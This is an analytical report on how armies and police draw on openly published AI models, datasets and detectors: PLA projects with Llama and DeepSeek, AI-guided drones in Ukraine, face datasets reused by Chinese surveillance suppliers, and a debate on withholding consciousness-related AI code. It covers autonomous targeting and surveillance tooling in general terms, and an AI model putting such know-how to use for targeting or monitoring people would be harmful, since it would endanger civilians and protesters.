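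Some of the papers seem to use distillation only to make a large model smaller, which is common practice, so the total of 80 should not be read as a count of copied American models. Головне в Україні's *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ*, which summarises the Reuters review, reports that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, where it could analyse video, navigate and help select targets without a radio link. A drone maker would want to do this whether or not the large model was American.

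Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyses security threats, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" built intelligence tools on American and Chinese models, including those of Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Its evidence included patent applications, which describe designs rather than working systems. The Llama and GPT-3.5 papers make the judgement credible, but they concern research projects. Anthropic, whose Claude 3 Haiku appears in another of the papers, told Reuters that it does not sell access to Claude in China.

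### Captured drones

Captured drones are better evidence of use than papers or procurement records, because they have been sent into battle. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published a description of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Its computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small processor module for robots and other machines that run AI models on board. The service reported that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself.

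The hardware is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it, because the service also thought that the drone navigated by comparing camera pictures with stored images of the ground, which would require a similar computer. Even a drone that recognises a tank may leave the decision to attack to a person. In many drones, the operator marks a target on the screen and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres, after jamming has cut the radio link. A drone that waits for an operator can use the same recognition program as one that doesn't, with only a few lines of code different.

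Ukraine's published description did not identify the V2U's recognition software. An obvious candidate is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of object detectors that researchers have published since 2015. YOLO passes the whole picture through a network once, whereas older detectors examined many parts of it separately. The network returns boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score, and the program then discards low-scoring and overlapping boxes. YOLO's smallest versions have around 3 million parameters and take up about 6 MB, so they run easily on a Jetson. An engineer can retrain one on a few thousand labelled pictures of armoured vehicles.

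Examiners could recognise YOLO if they could read the drone's storage, because each version has a characteristic sequence of layers. Encryption would prevent this, and a crash might destroy the drive. A Jetson can run almost any detector, so finding one in the drone does not show which detector the Russians used. The V2U is therefore evidence that Russia adopted commercial AI hardware, but its link to published AI code is only plausible.

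The evidence is better on the Ukrainian side because engineers there have talked about their work. Kateryna Bondar describes it in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Ukrainian developers retrain openly available models on pictures from the battlefield and run them on small, cheap chips. According to an estimate in the study, automatic guidance in the final approach raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and the figure would vary with jamming. Even half that improvement would matter a great deal to an army that loses most of its drones before they hit anything.

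Armed forces also use published drone software that is not an AI model. ArduPilot, a free autopilot that hobbyists began developing in the late 2000s, keeps an aircraft level and flies it along a planned route. In June 2025, 404 Media reported that Ukraine had used it in Operation Spiderweb, an attack on Russian bomber bases with drones hidden in lorries. One of ArduPilot's creators said he would never have predicted this.

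Open-source licences normally allow military use, so developers who object to it can't use the licence to stop it. Joseph Redmon, YOLO's original author, stopped doing computer vision research in 2020 because of its military uses and its effects on privacy, but others kept releasing new versions of YOLO.

### Authorised use by the United States and its allies

American forces have used open-weight models with the makers' approval. On 4 November 2024, three days after the ChatBIT story, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American defence and national-security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It extended the permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to NATO and several other allies in Europe and Asia. Its public terms still forbade military use by everyone else, including the PLA researchers who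 already had the model's files.

Scale AI, one of the contractors, introduced Defense Llama the same day. The company had fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine and the laws of war for tasks such as planning operations. Its advertisement showed the chatbot advising on which guided bombs an aircraft should use to destroy a building. Weapons experts told The Intercept that the answer was worthless. As with ChatBIT, the makers chose the demonstration, so it is weak evidence of how useful the system would be to an officer.

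OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 under a licence that does not prohibit military use. In November, Wired reported that American defence contractors had begun testing them, partly because they can run without an internet connection. The PLA has the same reason for running DeepSeek on its own machines.

| Military use | How the model or its answers got out | The maker's position | How far the evidence goes |
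|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Restricted release, then a leak; the researchers' own source is unknown | Forbidden | A trained model and the researchers' tests |
| AVIC's jamming study with Llama 2 | Open release | Forbidden | A simulation |
| PLA systems with DeepSeek R1 | Open release | Allowed by the licence | Requests, contracts and a few reported products |
| Unit 96941's model trained on GPT-3.5's summaries | Answers from a hosted model | OpenAI does not offer its service in China | A research paper |
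| Defense Llama | Open release | Expressly permitted | A product on offer |
| Ukrainian target recognition | Open release | Usually allowed by the licence | Use in combat |

DeepSeek's terms on military use depend on the version. The licence for the original V3, from December 2024, ruled out military use "in any way", but DeepSeek released R1 a month later under a standard licence with no such condition. It later used the same licence for new versions of V3. A PLA unit that used the first V3 would have broken a Chinese company's terms, although there is no sign that DeepSeek objected.

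None of these papers, tenders and weapon examinations shows a military obtaining AI code through a criminal forum. They would be unlikely to reveal such a purchase, because a tender names the product an army wants but not where the supplier will get it, and an army would hardly describe buying stolen training code in a journal. Hughes and colleagues left states out of their forum study, so it doesn't settle the question either. But armies have little need to use criminal forums for models they can download for free.

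## Surveillance uses in patents, police procurement and company reports

Researchers mostly have to study surveillance through documents, such as patents, research papers, police journals and AI companies' reports on customers they have banned. The software behind a city's cameras stays with the agency that runs it, so examiners can't take it apart as they can a captured drone. The documents are good evidence of where surveillance developers get their methods, but much weaker evidence of what the police run.

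### From papers to patents

Computer vision is the part of AI that extracts information from pictures and video. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues linked more than 19,000 papers to more than 23,000 patents that cite them to find out how much computer vision research goes into surveillance. The papers appeared between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the field's leading conference. *Nature* published the study in 2025.

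The team began by reading 100 papers and 100 citing patents line by line. It found that 90 of the papers and 86 of the patents extracted data about people. Nature Asia gives the same figures for the published version. Of those 90 papers, 35 dealt with parts of the body, usually faces, 36 with whole bodies, 18 with "human spaces" such as homes, offices and streets, and one with other personal traces. Only one paper and one patent were limited to non-human data. Some documents barely mentioned people. One paper claimed to improve object recognition, and its objects included "person" and "person sitting", which appeared only in tiny print in a figure.

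Nobody can read 23,000 patents that closely, so the team drew up a list of 57 words and phrases and had a program search for them. A patent that contained any one of them counted as a surveillance patent, and a paper counted as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cited it. By this measure, 50% of the papers from the 1990s that had any citing patents were used in surveillance, compared with 79% of those from the 2010s. The number of papers used in surveillance rose more than fivefold:

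$$\frac{2{,}327 \times 0.79}{664 \times 0.50} \approx 5.5.$$

Most of this growth came from an increase in patenting of every kind. The number of papers cited in patents rose from 664 to 2,327, so the number used in surveillance would have grown 3.5-fold even if their share had stayed constant. The number cited only in non-surveillance patents also rose by nearly half, from about 330 to 490, although Kalluri and colleagues call it relatively stable.

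The 79% figure is hard to interpret because the word list includes "hand", "office", "recommend" and "ad" as well as "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition". The team tested each word on ten patents that contained it and dropped unreliable words such as "store", but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of the patents containing a word were unrelated to surveillance, a random sample of ten would still miss all of them about 6% of the time.

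The share is also higher for papers than for patents. About 11,000 of the 23,000 patents, or 48%, contained a listed word. Suppose that every patent has a 48% chance of containing one, whatever its subject. A paper cited in three patents would then count as used in surveillance with a probability of

$$1 - 0.52^3 \approx 86\%.$$

A frequently cited paper is therefore likely to count even if it has no special connection with surveillance. This is less likely to explain the rise from 50% to 79%, because papers from the 1990s have had longer to collect citations. But patents may have become longer or begun to list more possible applications, and either change would raise the share.

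Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people. That definition includes a car's detection of pedestrians to avoid hitting them. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, counted only papers on six tasks, including face recognition, crowd counting and following a person from one camera to another. They found about 14,000 such papers among 260,000 computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019, or 5.5%.

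The 5.5% and 79% figures differ because Acharya and colleagues measured what papers are about, while Kalluri and colleagues measured what the patents citing them mention. Most computer-vision research is not about watching people, but much of it is useful for that purpose. For example, a paper on general object detection belongs to none of the six tasks, yet a police camera system needs object detection.

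China produced 42% of the papers on the six tasks in 2019, mainly because it produces so much computer-vision research. Those tasks made up 6% of its computer-vision papers, compared with 4% in the United States and the European Union and 7 to 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The count covers only papers in English, so it probably understates China's output.

A patent citation shows that an applicant or an examiner thought a paper relevant, but not that anyone ran the paper's code. An applicant may cite a paper as an inferior earlier method. In a manual check, more than 99% of the citation links in the database were correct, though it missed about a fifth of the real ones. Some patents state their purpose, such as one that proposes automated patrols of the American borders with Canada and Mexico. That patent only describes a plan, and we would need a contract or an inspection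 to find out whether a border agency bought such a system.

### MS-Celeb-1M

Datasets are easier to trace than ideas because researchers name the ones they use. In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people. It had gathered the pictures from the web without asking the people in them, and the dataset's licence allowed only non-commercial research. Harvey (2021), in *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)*, found that the "celebrities" included 798 journalists, along with academics and campaigners against surveillance. Microsoft also distributed a list of a million names, most of them without pictures, so that others could collect more pictures.

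A face-recognition network learns from such a collection to turn each picture into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The trained network also works on people who are not in the collection, so a police force can use it without having any of Microsoft's pictures. It can run the photographs in its own records through the network, store the resulting numbers and compare them with the numbers for a face from a camera.

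Companies that used the dataset in research included IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii, according to Fortune (2019). SenseTime and Megvii supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities monitor and detain Uyghurs. Researchers from Microsoft's Asian laboratory also used the pictures in a paper they wrote with colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology. Researchers from a laboratory that SenseTime ran with a Hong Kong university took names from Microsoft's list and collected about 7 million more pictures of 285,000 people.

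Research papers don't show that MS-Celeb-1M contributed to any system in Xinjiang. Harvey points to a SenseTime paper on inferring race and the shape of people's eyes, noses and chins, which could help single out an ethnic group. But academic face datasets often carried such labels, so the paper is weak evidence of a police purpose. Human Rights Watch had linked Megvii's face-recognition service to a police app in Xinjiang, then corrected its report to say that the app had never actively used the Megvii account. Gizmodo concluded that it was unclear whether the dataset had contributed to racial profiling there.

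Microsoft took the dataset down in April 2019, after Harvey and the *Financial Times* drew attention to its users. The company said it did so "because the research challenge is over", according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*. By June the files were back on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data. In October a face-recognition competition with prize money from Huawei offered a 25 GB download of faces cropped from the dataset. Microsoft researchers used the dataset in a paper that November and put a smaller version online.

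*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined what remained of MS-Celeb-1M and Duke MTMC, a set of campus surveillance videos that Duke University withdrew in the same month.

| After the withdrawals of April 2019 | MS-Celeb-1M | Duke MTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | Still on two public sites | No copies found |
| Datasets containing the original pictures | Five still available | Two still available |
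| Trained models | In 20 GitHub repositories | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a sample of about 20% | 54 | 73 |

Extrapolating from the samples suggests roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 370 of Duke MTMC in a single year after their withdrawal, mostly through derived datasets. The withdrawals may have prevented other uses, but these figures don't show how many. Neither maker clearly told researchers to stop using the data, so someone who had downloaded a derived version might not have known that anything was wrong.

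The licence on MS-Celeb-1M had even less effect. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories with models trained on the dataset, and 18 of them offered the models under licences that permit commercial use. A company that trained a network on Microsoft's pictures would have broken the licence fairly plainly. It was much less clear whether a company broke it by downloading a network that someone else had trained on them, although the product could be the same. Outsiders would also struggle to prove which pictures a commercial network was trained on.

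### Duke's video and its users in democratic states

The Duke MTMC dataset is an example of research of the same kind being used by opposing governments. In March 2014, eight cameras on the university's campus recorded about 2,000 people, mainly students walking between classes. The researchers published more than 14 hours of the video in 2016 for research on tracking people across several cameras. Software can do this by matching clothes and build, without a name or a clear image of the face.

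Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk used a Duke study's video of students, or datasets derived from it, according to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019). The *New York Times* had named all four companies as suppliers of face recognition to Chinese police. Two Chinese military academies also tested software on the video.

The US Army Research Laboratory had helped pay for the original recordings. *Duke Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) also lists research linked to the US Department of Homeland Security and to IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. One 2018 paper on recognising people across cameras appears both under IARPA and IBM and under CloudWalk, a Chinese police supplier, so an American intelligence programme and a Chinese company benefited from the same work without either having to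 steal it.

SeeQuestor, a company that supplied video-analysis software to Scotland Yard and the Queensland Police, helped to fund QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset for recognising blurred or distant faces that drew on Duke's video. The funding suggests that SeeQuestor expected the research to be useful, but it isn't evidence that SeeQuestor trained its product on those pictures. The Danish police's cybercrime unit and the European police agency Europol asked to download MegaFace, a face dataset that researchers at the University of Washington had published. A download request is only an early step, and an investigator might want a dataset to test a product before buying it.

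Democratic governments can do harm with this technology too. Kalluri and colleagues cite at least four Black men in the United States who were wrongfully arrested after face-recognition errors. But a wrongly arrested American may be able to sue and force the police to disclose which system they used. That makes errors more visible, so the number of known cases is a poor basis for comparing countries.

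Duke withdrew its dataset with a clearer explanation than Microsoft gave. One of the dataset's creators apologised in June 2019 and said the recording had broken the university's rules for research on people. The people recorded remained in the copies that others had already downloaded.

### Joseph Redmon's decision

Redmon, the author of YOLO, left the field in February 2020 because armies were using his work and it was being used for surveillance, which had worried him for some time. He wrote on Twitter that he had loved the work. At the end of his 2018 paper on his last version of YOLO, he wrote that many people doing such research worked for Google and Facebook and that the military paid for much of the rest. Google and the US Navy's research office were funding him at the time.

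Redmon's decision to leave the field had little effect on the supply of detectors. He had released YOLO for anyone to use for any purpose, and three other researchers published a fourth version about two months after his announcement. A researcher might slow down a project with fewer users by leaving, because nobody else would maintain the code, but YOLO was already useful enough for others to continue it. Redmon's statement is still good evidence of what a leading developer thought about the uses of his work, since he gave up a successful career over them. It doesn't show which agencies were using YOLO or how much they relied on it.

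### Chinese police and DeepSeek

Police purchases can provide firmer evidence than research papers. In 2021 the surveillance research firm IPVM found public documents describing a Chinese face-recognition system that Neusoft and Huawei were building to track foreign journalists. Harvey notes that Huawei researchers had used MS-Celeb-1M in a 2018 paper. The documents make the system's purpose unusually clear, but they don't connect Huawei's paper with the system's software, and a company of Huawei's size has many other sources of training data.

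There is less evidence about the use of language models by the police than by the army, whose tenders specify DeepSeek by name. Cheung and Lau rely mainly on articles in Chinese police and security journals. These describe video surveillance systems in which DeepSeek helps to analyse faces, vehicles and crowd behaviour in real time. One article proposes combining data on traffic, online behaviour and population to predict where trouble will start. Police are also trying out DeepSeek to combine case files, write incident reports and advise officers on the street.

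R1 and V3, the models that made DeepSeek famous, process only text, so a camera system built around either would need a separate vision program to recognise a face or a number plate. The language model could then turn an officer's request, such as "find the white van that stopped here twice", into a search of the vision program's records. DeepSeek has also published smaller models that read images, but Cheung and Lau don't say which model the police systems use.

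Cheung and Lau say that most of these applications are still pilots and that police mainly use DeepSeek to draft documents. This is plausible, since offices that adopt a chatbot usually start by using it for drafting. However, they cite Minxin Pei's *The Sentinel State*, which was published in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The book can support their point that Chinese policing depends heavily on human labour, but it can't show how officers use R1.

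Police academics have reasons to describe a fashionable domestic model as transformative. One of the articles presents DeepSeek as part of a new "combat power" for public security. Such articles are good evidence of official interest. Showing that DeepSeek has changed what happens to people on the street would require contracts, system manuals or testimony from officers, and a way to separate DeepSeek's effect from that of earlier cameras and databases.

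### Tools that OpenAI's customers were building

A company that hosts a model can sometimes see a surveillance tool while its developers are still writing it. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a banned group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. One of the group's main activities was writing sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, it collected posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and looked for political discussion about China, especially calls to attend human-rights demonstrations. The operators claimed that their findings went to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

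Another account in the group used ChatGPT to correct code that seemed to run the tool. The model that appeared most often in this code was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, run through Ollama, a free program for using language models on one's own machine. The operators used ChatGPT, a hosted model, to write and repair the software, and apparently used Llama, an open-weight model, for the surveillance itself.

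This division is practical because the Llama model is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Deciding whether a post announces a demonstration is fairly easy, and a small model can do it all day without a charge for each post. OpenAI could close its customers' accounts, but neither that nor Meta's ban on espionage could stop copies of the tool that already worked with Llama.

The code is the best evidence in this case because it specifies a particular model and version, a detail that a sales pitch would not need. But OpenAI could not confirm that the tool worked as advertised or that anyone had deployed it. The operators may have exaggerated their links to embassies to impress a buyer. OpenAI also has an interest in the subject, because it competes with Meta and presents its bans as part of a campaign for "democratic AI". Nothing in the account is implausible, but OpenAI's interest is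 a reason to want the code published or independently checked.

OpenAI described similar requests in *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025). One user wanted promotional material and project plans for a social-media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another user, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people it classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk were travelling. The proposal did not define those terms.

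Neither user asked ChatGPT to carry out the monitoring, and OpenAI did not know which technology they meant to use for it. OpenAI described the activity as the work of individuals rather than the adoption of its models by whole institutions. A few banned accounts are not enough evidence to judge how common such projects are.

### Published or leaked?

In every case here where the source of the research material is known, its maker had published it. Microsoft and Duke posted their datasets, Redmon gave YOLO away, and DeepSeek and Meta offered their weights for download. Many users then ignored the conditions. The clearest documented loss of control involved Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M dataset, which others copied and licensed commercially without Microsoft's permission. None of these cases involves leaked AI laboratory code. New users have taken up leaked government hacking tools, but those tools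 break into phones and computers and are not AI research code.

The methods of study make this result more likely. Patents cite published papers, and Peng and colleagues looked for datasets in published research. A supplier that had copied a rival's private face-recognition code would not mention it in either. The Qianyue code that OpenAI saw is a better test, because the programmer was not writing for publication. That code named a model anyone could download, but it is only one case.

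Surveillance agencies can buy finished systems, and their suppliers, like armies, can build on free detectors, datasets and model weights. Stolen material would help a supplier most where the published versions are clearly worse, perhaps in recognising faces from far away or in poor light. To prove such a theft, someone would have to compare the supplier's software with the original, which police contracts rarely allow outsiders to do.

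## The argument about publishing code for systems that might be conscious

Surveillance suppliers build on models and datasets that researchers released for free, and some researchers have released code for consciousness-like systems in the same way. Nobody appears to have publicly reported a leak, theft or harmful use of such code. The argument for withholding it is that somebody could copy a system that can suffer and then mistreat it or use it against other people, though this may never happen.

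### What anyone can download

Two theories of consciousness have each inspired several published agents. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store, the workspace, where all of those systems can use it. According to attention schema theory, the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, and people are describing what this model contains when they say they have experiences.

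*Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* (Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that uses a workspace to search 3D scans of real buildings for the source of a sound, such as a dripping sink. One network processes images and another processes sound. An attention mechanism, which gives some inputs more influence than others, sets how much of the new image, the new sound and the old workspace contents goes into the workspace. At the next step, the program feeds those contents back to both networks.

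In 2023 the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long and their colleagues drew on scientific theories to list 14 signs of possible consciousness. The agent's makers say it has at least six of them. All the code is on GitHub. One training run took about five days on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card for gamers, so a hobbyist could afford to copy the agent.

Giving agents an attention schema has brought modest benefits. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) reports preliminary experiments in which the best results came from agents whose schema helped to control their own attention. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell and Ziman, 2024) found that agents with a schema were better at judging what other agents were attending to, and that their own attention was easier to judge. They also did better at painting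 a scene together, but the schema helped only in tasks that involved another agent's attention. These agents are simple enough that a programmer could rebuild them from the papers without the original code.

The most important release concerns a structure that nobody designed. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched Anthropic's Claude models for information that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. A language model processes text in successive layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, $h$. The researchers measured how a small change in $h$ at layer $\ell$ alters the last layer, averaged the effect over 1,000 texts and stored it in a table, $J_\ell$. The formula

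$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

then gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Here "norm" rescales the numbers, $W_U$ is the table that normally turns the last layer into scores for tokens, and "softmax" converts the scores into proportions that add up to one.

The highest-scoring words often name something the model is working with but has not written. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude can answer without mentioning spiders, yet "spider" appears in the middle layers. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they deleted the most active patterns of this kind throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

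Anthropic released the code for this lens, the test prompts and a demonstration that runs on open-weight models, but not Claude's weights. The release therefore helps people find workspace-like structure without showing them how to create it. But models that anyone can download may already have this structure, since Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

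Gurnee and colleagues tested for access consciousness, the ability to report information, reason with it and use it to guide action. They take no position on whether Claude feels anything. The experts Anthropic invited to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) disagree about how separate that question is from access consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop workspace theory, expect the question to dissolve once science explains how the brain processes conscious information. Butlin and three co-authors think the results should make people slightly more inclined to believe that language models have experiences, but remain highly uncertain. They are also not convinced that the patterns form a single workspace, because Claude might use different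 patterns through unrelated mechanisms.

### Butlin and Lappas's case

In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) argue that researchers should publish most of what they learn but withhold some technical details.

1. **Somebody may be able to build a conscious AI system.** The 2023 survey found no system with more than a few of the 14 signs, but concluded that current techniques could probably produce most of them. It assumed that running the right computations is enough for consciousness, a view called computational functionalism. The philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious successors to language models within a decade at 25% or more, though he warned against taking the exact number too seriously.
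2. **Such a system might matter morally.** Many philosophers think that a being has a moral claim on us if it is sentient, meaning that some of its experiences feel good or bad. A conscious agent might well be sentient, since agents evaluate actions and outcomes.
3. **Technical details would let others copy it.** This is plainly true of a small agent like the one that Dossa and colleagues built. For a system the size of Claude, a copier would need the weights or an enormous amount of computing power, so a description would help only a few wealthy organisations.
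4. **Some of those people would mistreat or misuse it.** They might do so deliberately or through carelessness, and they would have more reason to copy a system with useful abilities. There is no known case, but the people who put commercial licences on models trained on MS-Celeb-1M had no trouble disregarding its maker's conditions.
5. **The makers should therefore give the full details only to vetted experts and authorities.**

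The conclusion also depends on secrecy working. Butlin and Lappas think that organisations could protect the information adequately, but they wrote before three researchers from a start-up got into OpenAI's private code through its user forum. A laboratory that can't protect its commercial secrets is unlikely to protect the design of a conscious machine any better.

This argument supports one of five principles that Butlin and Lappas ask organisations to adopt voluntarily.

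| Principle | What it asks of an organisation |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Give priority to research that helps prevent the suffering of conscious AI and explains its risks and benefits |
| Development | Build conscious systems only if they contribute significantly to those objectives, and take effective measures against suffering |
| Phased approach | Advance gradually, under strict and open safety rules, and consult outside experts |
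| Knowledge sharing | Publish information unless it would help irresponsible people create conscious systems |
| Communication | Admit uncertainty and avoid overconfident claims, including flat denials that AI could be conscious |

The fourth principle calls for "a transparent knowledge sharing protocol". The organisation must "make information available to the public, the research community and authorities", but only to the extent compatible with "preventing irresponsible actors from acquiring information" that they could use to "create and deploy conscious AI systems that might be mistreated or cause harm".

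The principle is broader than the argument behind it. Butlin and Lappas explain it by discussing a team that believes it has built a conscious system, and say that the team should not generally publish the full design. But the principle might also require a team to withhold a single component that it does not think is conscious, if somebody else could use it to complete a conscious system. The navigation agent's code would be safe to publish if the principle covers only full designs, but perhaps not if it also covers components. The narrower reading is easier to defend, because almost any advance in AI could turn out to be a component of a conscious system.

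Butlin and Lappas have an interest in the outcome. Conscium, a company listed among Lappas's affiliations, paid for Butlin's work on the paper. A company that wants to study AI consciousness would prefer voluntary principles to a ban. Whether the argument is sound does not depend on who paid for it, but someone with less at stake should assess the case for a ban.

### Metzinger's moratorium

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He feared that success would cause vast suffering, because software is so easy to copy. Butlin and Lappas share that fear, and accept that research could help, and perhaps encourage, people who would build conscious systems and let them suffer.

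They reject the moratorium for two reasons. First, research might identify necessary conditions for consciousness, so that designers could build useful systems that don't meet them, and it might also produce tests that companies could run during training. Second, stopping the research would not rule out conscious systems, because engineers looking for better performance might create one by accident.

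Butlin and Lappas use the example of the Perceiver, a general-purpose network design from 2021. Its designers wanted to process large inputs of any kind with little computation, so they passed everything through a small internal store. Other researchers later pointed out that this store resembled a global workspace. Dossa and colleagues object that the Perceiver doesn't send the store's contents back to the parts that process the inputs, so it lacks the broadcasting that global workspace theory requires. Butlin and Lappas claim only that it has some elements of a workspace, which is all the example supports.

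Their point now has better support. Anthropic did not design Claude's workspace-like structure, which was present before the company trained the model to behave as an assistant. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (Piefke and Doerig, 2024) reports a similar result on a much smaller scale. An agent trained to catch a ball was given spare capacity with no assigned purpose. An attention schema developed there, and it helped most when the agent was uncertain where its attention was pointing. Both results show that features linked to consciousness can arise from ordinary training, though neither shows that a system became conscious by accident.

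This creates a difficulty for both sides. A moratorium on research that knowingly risks consciousness would once have stopped only a few specialised projects. Now that Anthropic has published its findings, a laboratory training a large language model can hardly claim to be unaware of the possibility, so the same rule might stop most of the AI industry. But Butlin and Lappas's reply also weakens their own case for secrecy. If ordinary training produces these features, people who want a capable model will create them without reading papers on consciousness, and withholding such papers will protect very few systems. The tests become more valuable the more often the features arise by accident, but only if developers have access to them.

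### If consciousness requires life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Brains constantly predict the state of the body and its surroundings to keep the organism alive, and Seth sees these predictions as continuous with the chemistry by which living cells maintain themselves. On his view, a program on ordinary computer chips could imitate the predictions without being conscious. If he is right, no published code could make a machine suffer on today's hardware, so withholding code would not prevent any such suffering.

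Others draw different conclusions from similar facts. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms also connects consciousness with self-maintenance, but he thinks engineers could build a self-maintaining system with several competing needs and that it would be conscious. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that conventional computers could reproduce the brain's large-scale electrical patterns, which may matter for experience. No experiment has settled the disagreement.

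Butlin and Lappas respond that people have to act under uncertainty, and that conscious AI is a realistic enough possibility to justify precautions. This is a good argument for precautions with few drawbacks, but whether it justifies secrecy depends on how serious the drawbacks of secrecy are.

### What secrecy would cost

Science corrects its mistakes when other people can check the work, as Butlin and Lappas acknowledge. In the Claude research, for example, Dehaene and Naccache exchanged ideas with the researchers while the paper was in draft, and proposed tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, Claude read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it, and then had to name something else of the same kind. When the researchers deleted the pattern for the implied concept from the earlier workspace layers, Claude named that concept about five times as often.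 The pattern seems to have helped Claude hold back the obvious answer, a role the original experiments had not shown.

Dehaene and Naccache saw the work before publication, so a system of vetted experts could have produced this result too. But a company that does its own vetting could choose reviewers who are unlikely to find signs of consciousness. Butlin and Lappas point out that a company may have a commercial reason to ignore such signs in its product. Independent auditors would help if somebody else appointed them. Without the code, outsiders would have to take the company's word on whether its system is conscious.

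### Which details are sensitive?

An organisation that accepts the fourth principle still has to decide what to withhold. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) shows how hard that is. It discusses changes that would bring agents built on language models closer to global workspace theory. One change limits the workspace to 50 pieces of information. At each step $t$, the program ranks the current contents $W_t$ together with 50 new candidates $C_t$ by importance, relevance and recency, and keeps the best 50:

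$$W_{t+1} = \text{top}_{50}(W_t \cup C_t).$$

A competent programmer could write this line of code in a few minutes, and someone who had never heard of the theory might write it to keep an agent's notes from growing too long. The line could be part of what makes a system conscious if the theory is correct, but otherwise it just saves memory. A reviewer deciding whether to publish it would first have to know which theory of consciousness is true.

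Researchers may also recognise sensitive details only in retrospect, as happened with the Perceiver. Biologists can compare a published gene sequence with those of known pathogens, but nobody has a confirmed conscious machine to compare new code with. The broad reading of the fourth principle is therefore unworkable at present. The narrow reading is easier to apply, because a team with strong evidence of consciousness in a complete system, with its trained weights, could withhold that system without having to identify the crucial line of code.

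### Harm to a system and harm through it

Butlin and Lappas's principle covers systems that "might be mistreated or cause harm", which are two different dangers. A system can be harmed only if it is sentient, but even a system that isn't sentient can be used to harm people if it can do something useful for the person misusing it.

Harm to the system would be almost impossible to document. A chatbot that has learned from human writing can produce a convincing complaint of pain whether or not it feels any, so investigators couldn't rely on its testimony. The lack of reported cases is therefore very weak evidence that no harm has occurred. Even the best evidence about Claude doesn't settle whether it can suffer. Butlin and his co-authors note that its workspace patterns correspond to words, and that a person can think something is bad without feeling bad.

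If a system did suffer, the total suffering would depend heavily on how many copies were running, and a successful company runs far more copies than a thief or a hobbyist. Keeping the design secret would not help the company's copies. Butlin and Lappas address this case separately, advising that large-scale deployment of systems likely to be conscious is very unlikely to be justified. Following that advice would probably prevent more suffering than any limit on publishing code, but it would also cost the company much more.

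An army or a surveillance agency could use the published work to build harmful systems. The workspace agent beat an otherwise similar agent when both had small memories, but the difference disappeared with larger ones, so an army could get the same result by giving an ordinary agent more memory. *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace* (2024) describes a workspace that lets an agent apply what it learned from one kind of input to another, and *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025) adds a model of the agent's surroundings. A drone maker might want this ability so that a machine keeps working when its camera fails. But the transfer experiments used a simulated factory and a world of geometric shapes, which are both very different from a battlefield.

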